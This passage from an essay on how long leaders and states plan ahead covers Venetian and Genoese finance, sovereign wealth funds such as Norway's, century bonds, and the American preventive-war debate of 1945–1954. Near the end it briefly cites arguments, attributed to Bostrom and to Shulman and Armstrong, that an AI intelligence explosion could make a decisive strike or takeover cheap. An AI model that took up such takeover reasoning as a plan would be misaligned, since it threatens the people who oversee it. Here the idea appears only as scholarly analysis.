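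A city might have won its freedom during a boom that later ended. Stasavage tested for this by moving each city's date of self-government back a hundred years, and the pattern largely disappeared. He did not measure the barriers to newcomers directly, so that part of his explanation is a conjecture. Venice fits the pattern imperfectly, because some of its richest years came long after its first century of independence. When trade shrank, wool, glass and printing partly replaced it. But the city had perhaps 170,000 inhabitants in the 1560s and fewer than 140,000 when the republic fell, while London grew roughly tenfold over the same period.

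*States of Credit* (2011), Economic Sociology and Political Economy's summary of Stasavage's book on city-state debt, connects the two findings. The cities with the best credit often had the most closed governments, and some turned from trading centres into "rentier republics", whose rulers lived on interest and rents. Like the secure dictators in Robinson's model, Venice's nobles could look far ahead and still prefer less growth to more competition.

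### Genoa's patient bank

Genoa had an economy similar to Venice's, but its great families fought one another and its government changed hands repeatedly, sometimes passing to the king of France or the duke of Milan. A popular revolt made Simone Boccanegra Genoa's first doge in 1339, and one of the new regime's first acts was to burn the official list of the state's creditors.

In 1407 Genoa's creditors formed an association, the Casa di San Giorgio, which collected the taxes the city had pledged for its debts and paid the interest itself. It later governed Corsica and several colonies. Machiavelli admired how well the Casa ran its affairs while the city was in disorder. By 1598 Genoa could borrow at about 3 per cent, half what Castile paid, although its constitution had been stable for only seventy years.

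A state with short-lived governments could honour very long debts if the people managing the debts had a lasting interest in payment. In Venice the creditors sat in the government, and in Genoa they formed a separate institution alongside it. The Genoese arrangement did not lead the state to plan further ahead in other policies, and it did not help the republic outlast Venice's, since both fell under Napoleon's influence in 1797.

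### Was Venice wise or lucky?

Venice's fame rests partly on its own publicity. In the early sixteenth century the Venetian nobleman Gasparo Contarini attributed the republic's long life to a harmonious mix of monarchy, aristocracy and democracy. After the execution of Charles I, the British government asked the Venetian ambassador how republics survived. Venice also kept no official record of who said what in its debates, which helped its rulers appear to agree.

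People study Venice because it lasted, so they may credit its constitution for what was only luck. Stasavage's data on self-government allow a rough check. Of the 81 cities in his sample that governed themselves at some point, 56 had lost self-government by 1600, including 27 of the 30 in Italy. This implies that Italian cities lost their independence at a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year, the same as the death rate of states since 1816. At that rate, a city would have about a 4 per cent chance of lasting from 1172 to 1797, so we should expect one or two of thirty cities to last that long even if all their constitutions were equally good.

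Chance helped Venice survive at critical moments. In 1300 and 1310 conspirators planned to attack the nobles who had closed the Great Council, and the government learned of both plots just in time. A storm in 1310 also disrupted communication between two groups of rebels marching on St Mark's Square. Geography also did much to protect the city. The League of Cambrai overran most of Venice's mainland territory in 1509, but its armies could not cross the lagoon.

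Luck is a better explanation for the republic's long life than for its internal peace. Many Italian cities lost their independence after their own factions called in a lord, but Venice went more than four centuries after 1355 without a serious attempt to overthrow its government from within. The republic of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, also suggests that a state can last a long time even when its leaders serve briefly. It copied much from Venice, changed its head of state every month, and lasted until 1808. But two republics are a small sample, and historians would pay less attention to Ragusa too if it had collapsed in 1400.

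In May 1797 Napoleon, whose army already held the mainland, demanded that Venice give up its form of government. On 12 May the Great Council met without a quorum and voted by a large majority to abolish itself. The nobles feared a bombardment and an uprising, but by then many of their families also lived mainly off mainland estates, which they could hope to keep under a new ruler.

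## Sovereign wealth funds and very long public debt

When a Venetian noble voted to protect the lagoon, his own descendants stood to inherit the seats and houses behind it. Citizens who leave public money in a savings fund have a weaker claim on it, because it will belong to whoever lives in the country later, and any government before then can spend it. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments, is therefore a direct test of premise 3, the claim that a state acts on its leaders' time horizon.

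### How a fund pays people who are not yet born

Suppose a country sells oil worth 100 this year. If the government spends the money, later generations get neither the oil nor the 100. If it instead buys shares and bonds that earn 3 per cent a year after inflation, and governments spend only those earnings, every later generation can also spend 3 a year.

Withdrawing slightly more than a fund earns greatly reduces it over time. If governments take 4 per cent of whatever is left each year, a fund that starts at 100 falls to about 60 after fifty years and 37 after a hundred. If they take a fixed 4 a year, it is empty in less than fifty years.

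A leader must care more about legacy to save in this way than to build the harbour that costs 1 and pays 0.05 a year, because saving returns only 0.03 a year. A unit saved is worth about 1.99 to a state with a 0.5 per cent yearly hazard, but about 0.09 to a leader who has the average 24 per cent chance of leaving office each year and cares only about time in office. A leader facing those odds would need a legacy weight of at least 0.48 to save, compared with 0.27 to build the harbour.

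A fund is also easier to undo, because a successor can sell shares within days but cannot turn a harbour back into money. Suppose the founder expects a 3.6 per cent chance each year, the rate at which constitutions end, that somebody will squander the fund. A unit saved is then worth only about 0.63, even to a founder who cares fully about posterity.

There is a reasonable argument against saving oil revenue at all. If incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year, people a century from now will be more than four times as rich, so a fund transfers money from poorer generations to richer ones. The usual answer is that oil can be used only once, and the generation that happens to extract it has no better claim to it than any other.

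### Norway's fund, from the oil field to the budget

Norway found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and a government committee proposed a fund for the revenue in 1983. According to the Centre for Public Impact, the committee's members doubted that the state could commit itself to saving the money, so they also recommended limits on the budget. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and the first deposit followed in 1996.

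The Norwegian government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* sets out most of the fund's rules. All the state's net income from petroleum goes into the fund, including taxes on oil companies, earnings from the state's own stakes in the fields and dividends from Equinor, the majority state-owned oil company. The managers must invest everything outside Norway and in foreign currency. This keeps oil money from overheating a small economy, and it probably also spares the managers requests from Norwegian firms and regions for a share.

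Each year the Storting withdraws enough from the fund to cover the gap between the government's spending and its non-oil income. The Act also forbids the government to borrow for its budget while the fund has any capital. Without that clause, a government could leave the fund untouched and borrow instead.

The Act does not specify how much the Storting may withdraw. Under a guideline introduced in 2001, when Jens Stoltenberg was prime minister, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4 per cent and has used 3 per cent since the 2018 budget. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* explains that withdrawals should be lower in ordinary years, at about 2.7 per cent, because governments will want to withdraw more in a recession and will cut withdrawals only gradually after a market crash.

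Erna Solberg's government lowered the guideline for annual spending from Norway's oil fund from 4 to 3 per cent of its value. According to newsinenglish.no's *Government reins in Oil Fund use*, she and her finance minister had transferred more from the fund to the budget than any of their predecessors. The fund had grown so fast that they were already spending about 3 per cent of it, so the tighter rule barely limited them at first and mostly restrained their successors.

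A simple majority of the Storting can amend the Government Pension Fund Act, and it can exceed the spending guideline without amending anything. No one can take the fund to court, because the Act gives it no legal personality. Norway's savings therefore have much weaker legal protection than a constitutional clause would give them.

Yet governments leave a great deal of money unspent. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) forecasts that petroleum will bring in a net 686 billion kroner in 2026 and that the budget will take out 466 billion. The remaining 219 billion stays in the fund, together with 428 billion in interest, dividends and similar income. These two sums equal 29 per cent of total government spending, and the government could have spent them without selling any shares. The guideline measures withdrawals without temporary effects, such as an unusual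 bunching of tax payments in 2026. On that measure the government is spending 579 billion, or 2.7 per cent of the fund.

The ministry estimated that Norwegians had already earned rights to state pensions worth about 11,500 billion kroner, more than half of the fund's value at the start of 2026. A good part of the money will therefore go to people who can vote now, rather than to future generations, so these voters have a selfish reason to protect it.

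### What Norwegians argued about in 2025 and 2026

Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. It lost about 670 billion over the next three months, and NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) gives its value on 30 September as 22,014 billion kroner. That is about 2.3 trillion dollars, or nearly 4 million kroner for each inhabitant of Norway.

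The Norwegian government expected the fund to pay for 26.8 per cent of its budget in 2026, up from 21.5 per cent in 2024. Under the guideline, a rising fund allows more spending each year even if the percentage withdrawn from it barely changes. Solsvik and Wagner (2026) report in *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* that the Labour government has proposed taking 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, which is nearly 50 per cent more than in 2024 but only 2.7 per cent of the fund.

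The danger is a long fall in share prices. If the fund lost 30 per cent of its September value, withdrawals of 608 billion kroner would be almost 4 per cent of what was left. To get back to 3 per cent, the government would have to find about 146 billion kroner, between 6 and 7 per cent of its 2026 spending. Oil revenue would be little help. In MojaNorwegia's *Norway prepares for spending cuts against the backdrop of wars*, Stoltenberg, now finance minister, estimates that a 10 per cent rise in the oil price adds about 400 billion kroner to the country's wealth, while a fall in world share prices could cost around 2,000 billion.

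Labour governs without a majority and has to bargain over every budget. According to MojaNorwegia's *Budsjett 2027* (2026), on 25 November four parties had a draft with a lower diesel tax and cheaper travel passes, but they were still five votes short with a deadline of 7 December. In the spring the government had proposed saving 8.6 billion kroner over time by abandoning the Stad Ship Tunnel, which would let ships avoid a dangerous stretch of coast. The tunnel may have been a poor investment, but the guideline would not have favoured a good one either, since a krone spent on a tunnel uses up as much of the allowance as a krone of diesel tax cuts. Norway can therefore save for the long term and still spend the rest on short-term benefits.

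The fiercest argument over Norway's sovereign wealth fund was about ethics. Since 2004 the fund has followed guidelines under which it sells its shares in companies involved in serious abuses, usually on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics. In the summer of 2025 it sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel used in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested. On 4 November the Norwegian parliament told the government to review the guidelines and suspended the council's recommendations in the meantime. The vote was 85 to 17, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*.

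Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Stoltenberg said the rules were changed because the old ones might have forced the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that the government denied being afraid of upsetting the United States, where the fund keeps more than half its assets.

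In October 2026, a commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed letting Norway's oil fund buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for allied states within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also proposed ending the ethics council's right to recommend excluding companies. The council's head, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the proposals went through (his reasons are in ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026)). According to HotNews' *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*, any change needs the Storting's approval and would have enough votes if the government agreed, and the ministry's own plan is due in spring 2027.

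Parliament set aside an ethical framework more than twenty years old within a few months of the sale that caused the trouble. This can be read as patience, since the majority wanted to protect the returns that later generations will live on. But the spending guideline has no stronger legal protection than the ethical framework had.

### Funds under strain

Other funds have faced much harder tests. The figures for Kuwait and Nauru are rough, because neither published proper accounts.

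| Fund | Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait's foreign reserves | A tenth of state revenue goes each year to a fund for future generations, which nobody may draw on | About $100 billion, 1990 | Less than half, mid-1990s |
| Russia's National Wealth Fund, liquid part | Oil and gas revenue above a set price goes in | About $113 billion, start of 2022 | Under $40 billion, start of 2025 |
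| Alaska Permanent Fund | At least a quarter of mineral royalties goes in, and nobody may spend the principal | About $53 billion, 2016 | Over $80 billion, 2025 |
| Chile's stabilisation fund | Surpluses go in when copper is dear and come out in slumps | About $20 billion, end of 2008 | About $11 billion, end of 2009, and under $3 billion, end of 2021 |
| Nauru's phosphate trusts | Part of the phosphate royalties goes in for the time after mining | Over A$1 billion, around 1990 | Almost nothing, 2004 |

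Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and occupied it for seven months. The Kuwaiti government fled to Saudi Arabia and lived on its foreign investments, which it could still access through an office in London. It paid its citizens abroad, contributed to the coalition that expelled Iraq and then rebuilt the country, which together reduced its reserves by roughly 85 billion dollars. To do this, the government set aside its ban on spending money saved for future generations. Few Kuwaitis probably regretted that, because the spending helped restore the country those generations would inherit. Savings abroad can help a state survive an invasion, which benefits its current rulers as well as later generations.

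The rule faced a milder test in 2020, when low oil prices had almost emptied the government's ordinary reserve. Kuwait's parliament ended the compulsory yearly transfer and required one only when the budget was in surplus. Kuwait also lost several billion dollars on investments in Spain around the time of the occupation, and in 1999 an English court found that some of its own managers had defrauded it.

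Russia suspended its saving rule after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and later brought it back with different thresholds. It sold its sovereign wealth fund's yuan and gold to cover deficits. The fund's reported value fell much less than its liquid assets, because the finance ministry also counts shares in state banks and loans to Russian companies, which it could not easily sell. Investing abroad protects a fund from domestic politicians but exposes it to foreign governments. Western governments had frozen some 300 billion dollars of the central bank's reserves, including much of the fund's hard currency.

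Years of saving gave Russia the means to fight a long war under sanctions. Whether or not anyone planned it, the money went to the current government's war instead of future pensions.

Alaska's voters wrote the Permanent Fund into the state constitution in 1976. Since 1982 every resident has received a yearly dividend from its earnings, so several hundred thousand people have a reason to notice if politicians raid it. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent opposed using the earnings to pay for government. But when oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker halved the 2016 dividend to about 1,000 dollars, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature decides the payment each year. A 2018 law limits what the state may take each year to about 5 per cent of the fund's average value.

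Legislators cannot spend the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund without a change to the constitution, and it has survived. But they can spend the state's second savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, with a three-quarters vote in each house. It fell from more than 10 billion dollars in 2013 to about 2 billion in 2020. Requiring a large majority does not protect savings when nearly everybody would rather spend them than raise taxes or cut services.

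Since 2001 Chile's government has aimed for a budget that would balance at a normal copper price, which a panel of independent experts estimates. Andrés Velasco, finance minister under Michelle Bachelet, saved most of the revenue from the copper boom in a sovereign wealth fund and was very unpopular for it. In 2009, after the financial crisis, he withdrew about 9 billion dollars for a stimulus, as the fund's founders had intended, and both he and Bachelet ended their terms popular. The fund had not recovered when the pandemic came, and the government then spent most of what was left.

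Nauru, a Pacific island with about ten thousand people, became one of the richest places on earth per head after it took over its phosphate mines in 1970. Everyone there knew roughly when the phosphate would run out, and the island's leaders put some of the income into trusts, but the money was gone by the time Nauru needed it. The leaders bought hotels and office towers abroad and ran an airline at a loss. They also borrowed against the trusts' property and put money into a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. Between 1989 and 2003 the government changed seventeen times. In 2004 receivers for an American lender took over the trusts' Australian properties, including the tallest building the island owned in Melbourne.

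### Which rules hold

Comparative research suggests that the rules themselves have less effect than their designers claim. *Stabilization and Savings Funds for Nonrenewable Resources* (Jeffrey Davis, Rolando Ossowski and colleagues, 2001), an International Monetary Fund study of resource-exporting countries, found that spending followed export income less closely in some countries with funds. The funds had not caused this, because countries that were already careful tended to set them up. *Managing the Oil Revenue Boom* (Ossowski and others, 2008) covered about thirty oil producers and again found no clear effect of funds or fiscal rules on budgets. Governments often changed, bypassed or abolished the more rigid rules.

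Chad is an extreme case. The World Bank helped finance its oil pipeline on condition that a tenth of the royalties go to a fund for future generations. Parliament abolished the fund around the end of 2005, about two years after the oil began to flow, and the government spent the money. The Bank suspended its loans, but by then Chad had oil income and needed them less.

Naotaka Sugawara's *From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure* (2014) is more encouraging. Across 68 resource-rich countries between 1988 and 2012, government spending was about 13 per cent less volatile where a stabilisation fund existed. But smoothing spending over a decade is a smaller achievement than saving for a century, and careful governments may again have been the ones that created funds.

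Wolf Heinrich Reuter's *When and Why Do Countries Break Their National Fiscal Rules?* (2019) covers 51 national budget rules in twenty European Union countries. Governments followed the rules in only about half of all years, but compliance was higher where an independent body monitored the rule.

### Lending to governments that do not exist yet

A government that builds a sovereign wealth fund sets money aside that later governments must refrain from taking, while one that issues a very long bond receives money that later governments must pay back. Lenders therefore have to trust people who have not yet come to power, and perhaps states that do not yet exist.

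Britain began selling bonds with no repayment date in the eighteenth century, and the Treasury redeemed the last of them in 2015. Some of the debt behind them dated from the South Sea Bubble of 1720, so British governments had honoured it since the time of the first prime minister, longer than Venice's original debt fund lasted. The largest issue, the War Loan, took its final form in 1932.

Much of this record reflects convenience. Lenders could never demand repayment, but the government could repay most of the bonds whenever it liked. While market rates were above the 2.5 to 4 per cent that the bonds paid, no chancellor had a reason to repay them, so the government went on paying interest. When rates fell low enough, George Osborne replaced the bonds with cheaper debt. The Treasury returned every pound it had promised, but prices had risen more than fiftyfold since 1932, so a holder who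 had kept the War Loan throughout got back less than a fiftieth of its original purchasing power.

Germany sold bonds abroad in 1924 and 1930, partly to finance its reparations for the First World War, and Hitler's government stopped paying in the 1930s. At a conference in London in 1953, West Germany agreed to resume payment on reduced terms. The creditors deferred some of the unpaid interest until Germany was reunited, which might never have happened. Germany reunified in 1990 and made the last payment, about 70 million euros, on 3 October 2010.

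The Federal Republic of Germany, founded in 1949, finished paying debts from 1924, as the doctrine that Taft applied to Costa Rica requires. But the doctrine alone did not secure payment, and bondholders received nothing for most of the years between 1934 and 1953. In 1953 West Germany badly needed foreign credit and goodwill, and by 2010 the sum was trivial beside a federal budget of more than 300 billion euros.

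Argentina sold a hundred-year bond in June 2017, sixteen years after one of the largest defaults in history. It sold bonds with a face value of 2.75 billion dollars for about 2.5 billion. They paid annual interest of 7.125 per cent on the face value, or about 7.9 per cent on the purchase price. Investors ordered more than three times the amount on offer. President Mauricio Macri, whose government sold the bond, lost the 2019 election, and his successor's government defaulted in May 2020. By then, holders had received about 18 dollars in interest for each 90 they had paid. That summer they exchanged the bond for shorter ones, in a restructuring that gave creditors as a whole roughly 55 cents for each dollar owed.

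The price of Argentina's 100-year bond suggests that its buyers were not counting on a century of payments. At a yield of 7.9 per cent, about half of the bond's value came from the first nine years of payments and only a tenth from payments more than thirty years away. The yield was also about 5 points above that on long American government bonds. If lenders expected to lose half their money in a default, a gap of 5 points would compensate them for a 10 per cent chance of default each year, or a default after ten years on average. This estimate overstates the risk they expected, because lenders usually also want extra return for bearing risk.

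Selling the hundred-year bond required no patience, and an impatient government should be eager to issue one. A leader with a 24 per cent exit rate who cares only about time in office would value the obligation to pay 7.125 a year at about 22, and would receive 90 for taking it on.

### What a commitment device reveals

The intended lifespan of a long bond or savings fund is therefore poor evidence of patience. A bond shows that a government wanted money and that lenders thought the interest worth the risk. A fund with a rule on spending is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Whoever created it cared enough about the distant future to put money aside, but expected successors, or their own later selves, to be tempted to spend it. Norway's 1983 committee would not have recommended limits on the budget if it had thought governments were naturally patient.

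The motives of the people who set up a sovereign wealth fund can be less farsighted than its savings rule. Norway created its fund partly to keep oil money from driving up wages and ruining its other exports, which would have hurt within a few years. A party that expects to lose the next election may support a savings rule mainly to stop its rivals from spending.

Better evidence comes from what successors do when they could gain by breaking the rule. Kuwait broke its rule to save the country, Chile spent its savings on their intended purpose, and Nauru's governments used the money up. Norway is the strongest example of restraint. Governments of left and right have had the votes every year since 2001 to withdraw far more than they did, and most of the finance ministers who held back left office within a few years. The fund would not hold 22,000 billion kroner if leaders cared only about their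 own terms and states planned no further ahead.

This counts against premise 3, or at least against its strong form. But some of the restraint has been easy. The fund has more than doubled since the start of 2020, so governments have been able to spend more each year without breaking the rule, and voters will hardly notice any sacrifice. In the first years after 2001, when share prices fell and the fund was small, withdrawals ran well above the 4 per cent that the guideline then allowed, and governments waited for the fund to grow instead of cutting back. That did little harm when the fund paid for a small part of the budget. It now pays for more than a quarter, and no Norwegian government has yet had to cut pensions or hospitals to keep the rule.

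## Whether short horizons explain American restraint after 1945

Norwegian governments have left money in a fund when they had the votes to spend it, which suggests that some of them look past their own terms. The United States also held back when it alone had the atomic bomb, but according to the argument from short horizons, Truman passed up lasting dominance because he would not be there to enjoy it.

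The records of the time show a long argument over whether the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal, and people on both sides appealed to the future. If short horizons explained American restraint, the records should instead show officials ignoring the distant future, or mentioning it and giving it no weight.

### The case for attacking early

A preventive war is one a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. The main study of the American debate is Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89), titled for the idea that the American nuclear lead was losing value every year. Trachtenberg found that senior officials often discussed preventive war between 1949 and 1954, and that worry about the changing nuclear balance affected policy as a whole. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) traces the idea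 of preventive war among officials, officers, politicians and journalists from 1945 to 1955.

Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unallied country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disavowed the speech and later made him ambassador to Ireland. A week after the speech, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, for telling a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases if ordered to.

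The proposals continued in private under Eisenhower. A 1953 Air Force study warned that the country would soon be in a military position it could not manage, and would have to decide before then whether to risk general war. In May 1954, a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group briefed the president on deliberately bringing about a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger.

These advocates were worried about a danger about three to ten years away, and were willing to accept enormous immediate harm to prevent it. They were looking further ahead than an official who cared only about the next election, but nowhere near a thousand years ahead. They were also trying to avoid a loss. Bertrand Russell, who held no office, came closest among them to wanting permanent change, since he hoped for international control.

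### War as an option in NSC 68

The fullest official discussion came after the first Soviet test. Paul Nitze, director of the State Department's planning staff, led a team that wrote a review of national strategy between February and April 1950. *NSC-68*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, recounts how they wrote it. The review, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, compares four courses: continuing current policy, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of military and economic strength.

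The drafters rejected war but took the case for it seriously. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in every way that suited it, and that democracies could mobilise their resources only during an actual war. The drafters called the mobilisation argument powerful in the light of history.

The National Security Council's first objection to an atomic attack on the Soviet Union was that it would not work. The Council estimated that the attack alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most or all of Eurasia. The long war that followed would destroy free institutions in Western Europe and cripple the region's ability to recover. The Council also doubted that even destroying every planned target would bring the Soviet Union to terms, although it thought a heavy first blow might give the United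 States general superiority in a long war.

The drafters also expected a surprise attack to be "morally corrosive" for Americans. Many would doubt that the war was just, and even more people would doubt it in Western Europe, especially after a Soviet occupation had killed the most articulate opponents of communism. A tolerable international order would therefore be hard to build afterwards, and victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. The drafters did, however, want to pre-empt a Soviet attack if possible when one was already on its way or about to begin.

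The National Security Council expected the Soviet Union to be capable of a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. NSC 68 took 1954 as the critical date and recommended a military build-up, which its drafters hoped would postpone the danger while the Soviet system changed. Truman's term ended in January 1953, so he was weighing a large immediate expense, with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes, against a danger that would peak under another president.

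Truman asked for cost estimates before accepting the proposal, which was still under review when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Military spending then more than tripled within three years. Because of the war, it is impossible to know how much Truman would have spent to meet the 1954 danger alone, but much of the new money went to forces in Europe and to atomic weapons, which the fighting in Korea did not require.

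### Eisenhower and future generations

Dwight Eisenhower reopened the question in 1953. His officials set up Project Solarium, in which three teams each spent more than five weeks developing a strategy and presented it on 16 July. According to *A New Look for National Security*, George Kennan's team defended containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion while avoiding general war. The team believed time favoured the United States, because Soviet power would decay if Western countries could keep up their strength. Another team proposed treating any Soviet military advance as the start of general war. The last wanted to loosen Soviet control over Eastern Europe, the strategy with the greatest risk of war.

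None of the teams recommended attacking the Soviet Union outright. According to the minutes, Eisenhower thought winning a global war would be even worse than losing one, since no individual freedom would survive it. In October, the National Security Council (1953) adopted a basic policy that combined nuclear deterrence with military spending limited to what the economy could bear for many years.

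Between those two meetings, however, Eisenhower had considered the argument for war. In a September 1953 memorandum to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, he reasoned that if the United States had to remain ready to retaliate instantly for an indefinite period, the cost would lead either to war or to some kind of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment.

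This fits poorly with the argument from short horizons. The president was not recommending war, but concern for people not yet born pulled him towards it. He also knew that the contest might outlast his time in office, and he worried that it would never end. His concern for his own descendants did not always favour caution either. According to History News Network, he told the Queen of Greece in his second term that he would not want his children or grandchildren to live under Moscow, and told the British ambassador that he would "rather be atomized than communized".

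In public, Eisenhower ruled out starting a war. "We will not be aggressors", he promised in his January 1954 State of the Union address, as quoted by the National Park Service. That August, when a reporter raised the growing calls for preventive war, Eisenhower (1954) replied in *The President's News Conference* that such a war was "an impossibility today". He defined preventive war as a quick police action that avoided a later catastrophe, and said that a war that left several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead or injured did not fit that definition. Asked whether his objections were only military, he said that there were also moral and political ones, but that the idea was too ridiculous to need them.

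Eisenhower said publicly that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, although a study group had briefed him on it only three months earlier. His private comments were consistent with this refusal. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the land between the Elbe and Vladivostok starving and without a government. By the end of that year, the National Security Council's draft of its next basic policy ruled out preventive war and any act intended to provoke one.

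### Which of the reasons need a short horizon

The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948, none of them assembled. Even a planner with an unlimited time horizon could have done no more with them. But a government determined to keep its lead could have built bombs faster, so the shortage itself might reflect a short horizon.

American restraint may have reflected doubt that bombing would win, which has nothing to do with discounting. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities might kill as many as 2.7 million people without defeating the Soviet Union. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, assumes that a first strike would have destroyed Soviet nuclear capacity and prevented the Cold War, but American planners at the time were much less confident.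 By 1954, however, the United States had well over a thousand weapons, and the balance of forces was very different.

An American attack on the Soviet Union would probably have exposed America's allies in Western Europe to Soviet occupation. A leader with a short horizon would fear this because it would happen within months, but a patient one would fear it at least as much, since a ruined Europe would stay poor and hostile for decades.

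After a war, most of the burden of occupying or rebuilding the Soviet Union would have fallen on later presidents. A president who cared only about his own term would have had little reason to mention that burden, so Eisenhower's question to the officers about it counts against the claim that leaders ignored what would happen after they left office.

**Moral objection.** Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill millions of people in a surprise attack will think so no matter how much they discount the future. In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), Scott Silverstone argues that a widespread belief that preventive war was wrong did much to restrain both presidents.

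Public opinion is the reason for restraint that most clearly fits a short horizon, since voters can punish a president within a few years. But NSC 68 also raised concerns about how Americans and Europeans would regard a preventive war against the Soviet Union long after it ended.

Short horizons may help explain why the aftermath of a war and the loss of Europe seemed overwhelming to American officials. Suppose that a war would ruin the world for thirty years and then bring a thousand years of secure dominance. At the discount rate of about 1.5 per cent used earlier for a state, the first thirty years hold about 36 per cent of the value of the whole future. For a planner who weighted the next thousand years equally, those thirty years would hold 3 per cent. Such a planner would consider the losses modest, as long as the dominance was nearly certain to follow.

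No official in these documents made that calculation. The long-term aim in NSC 68 was a settlement with a Soviet government that had changed its policies, under a strengthened United Nations or a successor to it. NSC 68 does not mention a thousand-year American empire, even to reject the idea.

### Putting off a distant danger

David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) gives the best support for the view that leaders' short horizons mattered. Edelstein argues that established powers often cooperate with rising ones that may later threaten them because cooperation brings immediate benefits and the threat may never arrive. Leaders could act early against a rival whose intentions are uncertain, but they tend to wait, even though the danger will be harder to counter once it is clear. His cases are Germany after unification, the United States around 1900, Germany between the world wars, and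 the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. He finds that declining and rising powers cooperate more often than many theories predict, though the declining power sometimes regrets it.

The American record from 1945 to 1949 fits this well. The government demobilised most of its armed forces within two years, and in April 1947 the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission had to tell Truman how few usable bombs there were. Officials also expected the nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did, so they could postpone thinking about its end. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later.

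A patient government may also postpone action. Suppose that a rival has a one in three chance of becoming a deadly enemy, and that it will be clear in five years whether it will. A government that attacks now starts a needless war in two cases out of three. If it can still defend itself in five years, it does better to wait, even if it doesn't discount the future at all. Edelstein stresses uncertainty as well as time horizons, and his explanation does not depend on leaders expecting to die or leave office soon.

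One way to distinguish patient waiting from neglect is to ask whether a government spends money to keep its later options open. By that standard the Truman administration looks neglectful until about 1948 and much less so from 1950, when it began rearming for a danger some years off. Trachtenberg argues that American leaders avoided a confrontation in 1950 and 1951 partly because they were militarily weak, and became readier to take risks as the new forces arrived. Some of their early restraint was therefore a decision about timing.

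The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war, which seems to favour the people who thought time was on their side. But this does not show that the risk was small. The United States might have faced a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and avoided it, and a patient government in 1954 had to judge the odds without knowing the result.

### How patience can favour war or peace

Suppose one year of a country's ordinary life is worth 1, and a war of conquest would add 0.2 to every later year if it succeeded and destroy the country if it failed. At the rates used earlier, all the country's future years together are worth about 66 to the state, but only about 3 to a leader who has a 24 per cent chance of leaving office each year and cares about nothing afterwards. The table leaves out the immediate losses from fighting.

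| Chance of destruction | Worth of the war to the state | Worth of the war to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +9.3 | +0.4 |
| 30% | −10.6 | −0.5 |

If the war also brings an immediate loss of 1, the leader refuses it even at a 5 per cent risk, while a patient state would fight. The argument from short horizons assumes this situation. But if a war with a 30 per cent risk would bring an immediate benefit of 1, perhaps by saving the leader from defeat at home, the leader would start it and a patient state would refuse. An actor that expects to endure has more to gain from lasting dominance and more to lose by risking its existence.

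The possibility of preventive war strengthens the argument that patience favours aggression. Suppose that leaving the rival alone adds a 1 per cent chance of destruction every year for ever, and that war would remove this danger. The state could accept up to about a 40 per cent chance of destruction in the war, but the leader would accept only about 4 per cent, because most of the danger lies beyond his time in office. Eisenhower used the same reasoning in his remark about future generations, as did the officers who wanted to fight before 1954.

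The highest risk a patient state would accept is much lower if the danger is temporary. It falls from about 40 to 26 per cent if the rival will collapse after forty years, as the Soviet Union roughly did, and to about 9 per cent if the danger will last only ten years. Kennan's team and the advocates of preventive war could therefore have cared equally about posterity and still disagreed, because they differed over whether the Soviet threat would fade.

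The immediate cost also matters. Shulman and Armstrong, like Bostrom, argue that AI could make it far smaller than it was between 1945 and 1949. In their account, this would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones. With no risk of destruction, the war in the example is worth about 13 to the state and 0.6 to the leader. A leader who cared only about his own term would then also start it if the immediate cost was below 0.6.

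## How the horizons of AI systems compare

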